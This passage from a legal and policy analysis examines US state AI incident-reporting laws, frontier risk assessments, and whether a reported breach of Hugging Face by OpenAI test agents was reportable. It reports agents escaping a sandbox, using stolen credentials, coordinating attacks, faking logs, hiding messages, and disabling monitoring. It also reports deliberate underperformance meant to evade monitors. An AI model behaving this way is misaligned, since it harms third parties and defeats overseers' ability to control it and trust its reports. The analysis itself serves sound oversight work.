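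The history of SB 53 favours the narrower answer. The July draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the legislature deleted "scheme" and "course of conduct". A scheme is one plan carried out through many acts, so a court would hesitate to call a four-month campaign one incident merely because one person planned it. New York's first RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), avoided this problem because it did not limit critical harm to a single incident. Oddly, the narrower answer makes a developer least likely to have to report a slow campaign, which is the kind that leaves the authorities the most time to intervene.

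### When the line is crossed

Harm can grow over time, and the reporting period cannot begin until there is a reportable incident. Suppose somebody releases a pathogen created with the help of a frontier model. The police tell the developer about the model's role on day 12, when 10 patients are seriously ill. The 40th serious case appears on day 20 and the 51st on day 26.

On the strict reading, the event does not become a materialised risk until there are 51 casualties. California's 15-day reporting period then begins on day 26 at the earliest, so the developer has until at least day 41 to report. On the loose reading, the developer discovered the incident on day 12 and must report by day 27.

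In New York and Illinois, a developer's reasonable belief starts the 72-hour reporting period, so the period can begin before anyone has counted 51 casualties. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois rule as requiring a belief that an incident "has occurred", so a forecast of 51 casualties is not enough. But if there are 40 patients on day 20 and the disease takes a week to produce symptoms, the developer may have good reason to believe that more than 50 people are already infected. If so, and if infection counts as an injury, the report is due on day 23, even though the count is still below 51.

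New York almost had a weaker trigger. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, her memo on the planned amendment, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, started the 72-hour reporting period at the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred. A company could have delayed the deadline by putting off that determination. The final amendment kept this trigger but added reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which was also in the original act.

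The word "discovering" in California's statute is open to a similar abuse. A developer clearly discovers an incident when it knows that the total has passed the threshold. The statute does not specify whether a developer also discovers one when it has strong clues and chooses not to follow them up. When California courts decide whether someone has sued in time, they often count the time limit from when the person had reason to suspect wrongdoing, and they might apply the same idea here. Even so, SB 53 does not require a developer to count the casualties or add up the losses, and it is mostly hospitals, insurers and victims who have that information.

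After the first filing, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that this lets developers revise a report as information comes in. This should make it easier to file early, since nobody expects the first figures to be final. The option does not help while the total is still below the threshold, because no initial report is due yet. And because amending is optional, a developer that reported 51 casualties would not have to tell the state under this provision that the number had reached 5,000.

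### Three real disasters

AI played no part in the following events. To test only how harm is counted under the measures, we assume that in each case a frontier model materially contributed and behaved in one of the three ways the definition lists.

**The anthrax letters, 2001.** Someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The surviving envelopes are postmarked 18 September and 9 October. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least 22 anthrax infections, five of them fatal. Even if every infection counted as a serious injury, the total would be far below the 51 needed to meet the threshold.

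The answer therefore depends on what counts as damage to property. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012), in *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks*, estimated that cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million. The FBI put the total damage at more than $1 billion. If only decontamination counts, the letters fall far below the threshold. They pass it if the FBI's whole figure counts as damage to property and the letters count as one incident.

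The second condition is also uncertain. The Justice Department concluded that one man, the Army scientist Bruce Ivins, sent all the letters, which suggests a single cause. But the two mailings were three weeks apart, and it would be natural to call them two attacks. If the total was only a little over $1 billion, splitting it between two incidents would put both below the threshold. The date of discovery would also have been hard to fix, because the last of the large contaminated postal centres did not reopen until 2005.

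On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. They killed 13 people, and more than 5,000 sought medical treatment. Property damage was slight, so whether the attack would meet the harm threshold depends on how many survivors were seriously injured.

*Report on 640 Victims of the Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Takasu, Ishimatsu and colleagues, 1996) describes the patients one hospital treated that day. Five were in a critical condition, and two of them died. The hospital admitted another 106 with mild to moderate symptoms and sent the rest home after six hours of observation. If any admission to hospital makes an injury serious, this hospital's patients alone pass the threshold. California's workplace test would exclude patients admitted only for observation. If a serious injury has to be life-threatening, this hospital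 adds only a handful, and the city's total could fall short of the 51 needed, though commonly cited counts put the severely injured across the city at about 50, which together with the dead would pass.

"Single incident" is easier to apply to the Tokyo subway attack, because five men carried out one plan within minutes of each other on one subway network. A court that treated each train as a separate incident would probably find that none of them reached 51 deaths and serious injuries, if it defined serious injury narrowly. The death toll can also rise decades after an attack. A woman whom the gas had left severely disabled died in 2020, 25 years later, bringing the toll to 14.

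On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware, which spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, began wiping computers around the world. The US government later attributed it to the Russian military. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. It lists losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building-materials company Saint-Gobain and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, among others.

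Much of this total was lost business, which may not count. But it is large enough to pass the threshold even if only an eighth of it was the cost of destroyed data and replaced machines. Merck's insurance dispute gives some support to treating wiped computers as damaged property. The company claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, although those policies expressly mentioned computer data.

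The phrase "single incident" matters more in this case. Releasing one piece of malware looks like one incident, however many companies it reached. If a court instead treated each victim's loss as a separate incident, nearly every loss would fall below $1 billion. Merck's might reach the threshold if the court accepted the company's own figure and counted its lost sales.

It would also have been hard to name the day a developer discovered that the total had passed $1 billion. Maersk published its first estimate seven weeks after the attack, in its ordinary half-year results, and other companies followed in theirs. The $10 billion estimate became public more than a year after the attack.

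## What a risk assessment predicts and what an event shows

A large frontier developer must publish its method of judging catastrophic risk long before any casualties or losses occur. Whether a catastrophe follows is weaker evidence about that judgement than people are likely to think. Developers seldom make a forecast precise enough for a catastrophe to prove it wrong, and catastrophes are so rare that a few years without one do little to show it was right.

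### How developers assess a catastrophic risk

An assessment usually starts from a threat scenario, an outline of who might cause harm with a model and how. For biological weapons, the attacker might be a terrorist group, a lone individual or a state. Several specialists cited in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) fear that AI could make it easier for groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, to carry out such attacks. In cyber scenarios, the attacker may be the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to severe harm, one in which a malicious person uses the model and another in which the model takes unauthorised actions without malicious direction.

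The developer then tests whether the model can do what the scenario requires. Some tests are automated sets of problems, and in others experts spend days working with the model. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy calls for stronger protection. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running software that blocks them, or vetting the people who get access. Finally, it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

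The company normally uses words, not a number, to describe how likely it is that more than 50 people will be killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed as "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. If such misalignment existed, the report rates Anthropic as "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The state laws allow these descriptions because they put no number on a "material" risk either. Words may be more honest than a made-up percentage, but one reader could take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another 80%, and no later event could show which of them had understood Anthropic correctly.

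Companies may also set their thresholds for a different scale of disaster than the laws do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the company's thresholds, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 60 people would fall far short of that but still exceed the harm threshold in all three states.

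### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's assessment of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how such a judgement is reached. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

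A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In exercises led by experts, it also escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

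This is strong evidence that Astra can do something dangerous. The likelihood that anyone will be harmed also depends on who gets access, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves and whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model on 3 September. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help from people trying to get round its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

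An exact figure such as 91.5% does not give the probability of a catastrophe. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so the attacker's real chances could be much higher or lower. Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a test of how models respond to biology questions. One Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57% in early November. The filter had become less obstructive, which is probably an improvement, but an assessment made at launch would not have included this change.

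A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform without detection when testers push it to evade their monitors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, than in that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

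### Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, as Anthropic explained when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026.

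Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could stand in for scarce human experts.

Outsiders cannot easily check a judgement of this kind. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that most of Anthropic's case rested on exercises with human participants, in which the models fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that nobody knows what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that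 experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wants to know how high such numbers would have to be to change the decision.

His objection is good, because if a company decides whether results cross the line only after seeing them, no result can prove its earlier description of the line wrong. Anthropic could reply that a fixed score would be worse, because particular tests soon become too easy for models and experts can consider weaknesses that a score misses. But the company could still describe in advance the kind of performance that would change its mind.

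The Astra and Opus 5.5 findings are not harms, and neither would require a company to report a critical safety incident. A model may reach the Critical level and never injure anyone, or could contribute to a disaster despite being below every threshold.

### A test with real people in a real laboratory

The weapons scenarios depend on uplift, which is how much more likely or more able a person is to complete a harmful task with a model than without it. A model can answer difficult questions about viruses and still be of little use to a beginner doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this point.

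The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

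The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2%) in the chatbot group did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference too small to show whether chatbots helped or hindered. The chatbot group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Even that gap narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

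Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that chatbot access made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots cutting the chance of success by a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The same model estimated a ratio of 1.3 for completing the entire core sequence, with an interval about as wide, so the 1.4 should not be multiplied once for each step of the procedure.

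Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the chatbots would help. Anyone who had based a risk assessment on these forecasts, or on the chatbots' high scores in written tests, would have expected far more uplift than the experiment found.

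However, the result does not establish that uplift was small. The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and they warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had just four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of those in the chatbot group never uploaded an image to it. A determined group would also have longer than the experiment's eight weeks. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would find hard.

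Uplift is also only one part of the risk. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 1,000. Uplift that multiplies each group's chance by 1.4 raises the yearly risk to about 1 in 700. If easier access to expertise also leads another 40 groups to try, the risk is about 1 in 140. Laboratory experiments cannot measure how many groups would try.

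The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The newer evidence comes from a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes, according to OpenAI's account quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI adds that it does not yet have a threshold for how much uplift would be concerning. The simulation assumed a well-equipped facility and included no novices, so it cannot replace the trial. It may better reflect the long-run danger if laboratories let models run the equipment and beginners no longer need manual skill.

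### What one catastrophe would show

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 50 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

A regulator might believe there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 50 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Of 10,000 possible worlds that match these beliefs, 1,000 are high-risk, and about 20 of those have a catastrophe in the first year. About 9 of the other 9,000 also have one. If a catastrophe happens that year, the regulator must be in one of these 29 worlds. Since 20 of them are high-risk, the probability that the risk is high rises from 10% to about 69%.

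Suppose three years pass without a catastrophe. This happens in about 941 of the 1,000 high-risk worlds and about 8,973 of the 9,000 low-risk worlds, so high-risk worlds still make up about 9.5% of those that remain.

| | At the start | After one catastrophe in the first year | After three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 50 | 10% | 69% | 9.5% |
| Chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 31% | 90.5% |
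| Average yearly risk | About 1 in 345 | About 1 in 71 | About 1 in 357 |

A single catastrophe should greatly change the regulator's view of the risk, but it would not prove that the earlier assessment was careless. There would still be a 31% chance that the risk had been 1 in 1,000 all along and the catastrophe was bad luck. Even if the risk was high, the developer might have done everything a competent company could to detect it. Whether the developer was careless depends on what it knew, tested and ignored before the event.

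The catastrophe also would not end the disagreement between people who began with different beliefs. A sceptic who had given the high-risk hypothesis a 1% chance would raise it to about 17%, while someone who had given it 50% would raise it to about 95%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same event, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before.

Quiet years are even weaker evidence. It would take 39 of them to lower the probability of the high-risk hypothesis from 10% to 5%. That calculation also assumes the yearly risk stays constant, which is unrealistic because companies replace their models every few months. In a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, Help Net Security reports. The figure was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. By this measure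 the models became safer, while their skill at finding software flaws increased. A quiet year with one model is therefore poor evidence about the next, which could be more or less dangerous.

Investigators would also learn how a catastrophe had happened. If they found that terrorists had made a new pathogen by relying on a model in place of the experts they lacked, and the model's developer had judged it to be below CB-2, the event would directly contradict that judgement. If criminals had used Astra to break into a well-defended power grid, OpenAI's finding about capability would look correct, but its confidence in the safeguards would have been mistaken.

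An event can also reveal a risk that the assessment did not cover. In July 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 at the High level in cybersecurity, one below Critical. Those levels measure what a model can do, not whether it will attack systems it has no permission to access. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI built a test for that behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in public releases, tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra did so in none.

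Companies revise their assessments in response to events, but the revisions can be hard to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low". By September, after disclosing incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". An increase is what one would expect, but without numbers outsiders cannot tell whether the company's estimate rose by a tenth or tenfold.

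### Whether a prediction counts as evidence

Because experience is a poor guide to rare disasters, laws about them have to rely partly on predictions. Critics of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, thought this was a mistake. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he called for rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

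In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert group he then convened argues that such evidence should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases, as well as harms that have already occurred. The group writes that no one needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage.

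A prediction can be evidence, but nuclear weapons are an unusually favourable example. Before the first test in July 1945, physicists had a well-confirmed theory of fission and careful measurements to put into it. Even so, scientists at the test bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The result was about 20,000 tons. There is no comparable theory for calculating casualties from an AI system's test score, and forecasters were far off when they predicted how much chatbots would help in the 2025 laboratory trial.

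Bommasani and colleagues claim little certainty. They follow an international scientific report that counts scams, abusive imagery, bias and privacy violations as established harms, and places AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which the evidence is "unclear but growing". Experts looking at the same evidence on the second group disagree about whether a large-scale disaster could come within months or is decades away.

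Events since June 2025 have affected the two main fears differently. The fear about cybersecurity can no longer be called hypothetical. Singer and colleagues point out in the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The critics can still reply that such events have done little damage compared with the law's $1 billion threshold.

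The sceptics have a stronger case in biology. Many argued at first that a chatbot offered an attacker nothing more than a search engine did, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026). Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, disagrees, because getting an assembled answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. The 2025 trial compared these two situations and found at most a modest advantage for chatbots, though it used models that are now old. Transformer also notes that people with a motive for a biological attack rarely have the expertise to carry one out. That explains why such attacks have been rare, but it is only partly reassuring, since the concern is that AI might supply that expertise.

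Some evidence is neither a prediction nor a record of harm. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons, including research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not determine whether anyone meant harm. The cases make the threat scenario more credible because they show that people bring dangerous subjects to chatbots, but they do not show that any of these people could have built a weapon. The Irish Times cites a University of Cambridge study of Boko Haram, whose militants used several chatbots for help with combat operations and explosive devices. This is better evidence about motive because the group's violent aims are not in doubt.

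Predictions deserve more weight when they could turn out to be wrong. In the same article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, anticipates an alarming advance in AI's biological abilities and "potentially" a serious hacking or bioweapon incident within a year. Because of the word "potentially", a year without an incident would not contradict his forecast. Had he put the chance of an incident at 80%, such a year would have been strong evidence against it. A regulator who gave the 80% forecast a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise expected a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, would lower that 10% to about 2% after a year without an incident.

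Another problem is that the developers making these predictions know the most about their models but also have the most to lose from an alarming forecast. Bommasani and colleagues note that tobacco companies suppressed independent research and that oil companies misrepresented what they knew about the climate, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They recommend that outsiders verify developers' claims.

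SB 53 gives officials some of the information they need to compare an incident with what the developer had predicted. But it does not require developers to include that comparison in their incident reports, or Cal OES to make it. The public cannot easily make it either, because the state's annual reports on incidents will be anonymized and readers will not know which developer's forecast to look up.

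## Incidents that cause no qualifying harm

A state can compare a forecast with an incident only if it learns of the incident. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, so a developer need not report most failures that hurt nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Whether OpenAI had to report this to California depends mostly on the fourth category.

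### When deception is reportable

A developer must report deception by a frontier model only if four conditions all hold:

1. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".
2. It does so to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.
3. It does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
4. It does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

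Suppose a developer uses a model to write software, and a separate program checks the model's log for forbidden actions. Outside of any test, the model copies some files to an external server and deletes the log entry, misleading its developer in order to defeat the monitoring. The developer must report the event if it shows that a catastrophe is materially more likely, even though no one has been hurt.

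The deception category applies only when a model deceives its developer and the deception is aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, so lying to a customer would not qualify. Arnold and Llerena describe a test in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked a model to update a web app. Instead of doing the work, the model took a screenshot of a fake version of the app. This deception would fall outside the category because it disguised an unfinished task without weakening any safeguard, and because METR was not the model's developer.

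The exclusion for evaluations is sensible. Developers test whether models will deceive by putting them in situations that tempt them to do so. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to file a report each time a model deceived in such a test, which would give companies a reason to run fewer tests.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test used agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

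OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, using stolen credentials among other methods, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack a real company. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

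OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without connecting it to OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI has claimed that it became aware of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after the attack took place.

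In its first statement, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, but according to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face may have been describing only the busiest part.

Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability. OpenAI probably meant only its own customers, since the two statements would otherwise conflict.

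Nobody died or was injured. Hugging Face presumably had to pay for an investigation and repairs. Arnold and Llerena stress that the attack imposed a real cost on a company that had nothing to do with the test, but they describe the monetary harm as limited.

### Why the categories that require harm do not clearly apply

OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for days, but the incident does not fall under the loss-of-control category because that category requires death or bodily injury. The category for stolen model weights has the same requirement.

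It is less clear whether the breach belongs in the category for materialised risks. On the strict reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when harm reaches the full figures, so the breach falls short. On the loose reading, any harm counts if the same conduct could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, and they had also evaded their developer's control. They probably caused harm of some kind by copying data and forcing a company to repair its systems.

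The loose reading therefore depends on whether the attack could foreseeably have led to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Arguably it could have, because many companies download models and software from Hugging Face, and an intruder who tampered with them might reach thousands of other networks, much as the NotPetya malware spread from a single accounting program. But the agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered what its customers download.

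The Attorney General's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. But a company can foresee a break-in without foreseeing a billion-dollar disaster. A developer that relied on the loose reading would have had reason to report the breach, though few lawyers would have told it that the law required a report.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

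An agent can break through a barrier without deceiving the person who put it there, just as a burglar can force a window without showing a guard a forged pass. In July 2026 the public knew mainly that the agents had broken through a barrier.

Arnold and Llerena wrote that month that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena also considered that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. It was not yet publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

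Better evidence of deception appeared in late August, when METR published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed within agreed limits. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs can mislead developers, who use them to see what their systems have done.

How well the faked entries fit the statute depends on whom they were meant to mislead. They fit well if they hid the agents' activity from the people or programs monitoring it. If they only made a test answer look honestly earned, OpenAI could argue that the agents had cheated in an exam rather than subverted its controls. The stolen credentials do not help the case, since they misled the systems of Hugging Face, which was not the developer.

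OpenAI could also argue that software does not intend to deceive anyone. Arnold and Llerena expect this to be a problem, because deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's "intentions". But the statute refers to deceptive "techniques", which suggests that a court should focus more on the method than on any state of mind. It could ask whether the conduct would have misled a competent person overseeing the system.

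The words "to subvert" make purpose relevant again. The agents' final aim was apparently to do well in the test, and they defeated the controls only because the controls were in the way. This is a weak defence, because someone who drugs a guard to rob a bank has still acted to disable the guard.

The state has since alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That allegation concerns OpenAI's models in general. The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any of them did so by deception during ordinary work, the event would fit the first three conditions better than the Hugging Face breach does.

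### Whether the evaluation was exempt

SB 53 excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the text does not support KQED's July report that SB 53 "expressly excludes" that kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the condition that the behavior occur outside such an evaluation is arguably met, since to their knowledge the test did not contemplate an attack on a real company.

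In the hacking test, the models were asked to attack only the targets set for them. This answers OpenAI's best reply, which would be that models in a hacking test are asked to defeat security measures and that its sandbox was one.

An earlier test of an Anthropic model, Mythos, is a closer case. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. If any of this involved deceiving Anthropic, the escape would probably be exempt because the researcher had asked for it, but the additional steps, which he had not requested, would be harder to excuse.

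The exclusion is also narrower than KQED implies because it appears only in the deception category. If a model escaped during a test and injured somebody, the developer would have to report a loss of control whatever the test was for. Mission Local makes a similar mistake when it describes SB 53's reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

Developers test their most capable models before release, often with the safeguards off. If every incident during an evaluation were mistakenly treated as exempt, the state would receive the fewest reports about these unreleased models, which are also the ones the public knows least about.

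### Whether the breach showed a greater risk of catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach cost little money and hurt nobody, and they see only a distant connection between it and a future event that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property.

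Whether an incident qualifies depends partly on the baseline from which the risk must have increased. An incident usually reveals a danger that already existed rather than making the model more dangerous, just as a crash may reveal that a car's brakes were always faulty. If the statute requires the risk itself to have risen, hardly any incidents would qualify. The word "demonstrates" suggests that an incident qualifies if it shows the risk to be materially higher than people had reason to believe.

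On that reading, the breach arguably counts as a materialised catastrophic risk. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6's hacking skill as High, but it built a test of whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to enter only after the breach. The agents had also coordinated in large numbers without OpenAI noticing. One would expect to find the same skill, willingness to act without permission and weak oversight behind an autonomous cyberattack that caused a catastrophe.

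The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes a joint statement of 4 September in which the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws also called the agents' behaviour a warning shot. Having publicly described it as a warning of something worse, OpenAI will find it awkward to argue in court that the breach showed no material increase in risk.

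The breach could fall outside the statute, which concerns the risk of a disaster on a particular scale. It did not show that the agents could or would cause such a disaster, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public models have. However, the definition of catastrophic risk covers the development and use of a model as well as its release, so a danger that exists only inside the laboratory still counts.

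On the evidence now public, the agents probably did deceive OpenAI, and the exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. A court could reasonably go either way on whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the statute sets no numerical threshold for "materially", OpenAI could not have been sure either.

### Deciding before the facts are in

Arnold and Llerena make a more general objection to the category. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event signals a greater risk, until it has investigated. Incident reports are meant to produce that kind of information, yet the statute requires a report only when the developer already has it.

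If OpenAI discovered the breach by 21 July, when it announced its responsibility, California's 15-day reporting period ended by 5 August. OpenAI did not publish its full account until 26 August. On 5 August, a company in its position could have said, perhaps honestly, that it had found a break-in but had not yet established any deception.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told legislators in September 2025 that the facts might not all be known by the 15-day deadline, and asked for flexibility. A California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis reprints their letter. OpenAI's five weeks suggest they were right about how long an investigation takes. An early report that the developer can correct is a better remedy than a flexible deadline. SB 53 already permits this, but it helps only if the duty to report begins while the facts are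 still uncertain.

New York and Illinois partly avoid this difficulty because their 72-hour period starts with a reasonable belief. A developer that found tampered logs on the second day of its investigation would have reason to believe that a model had deceived it, but it would still have to form a view about catastrophic risk.

### What California's officials said

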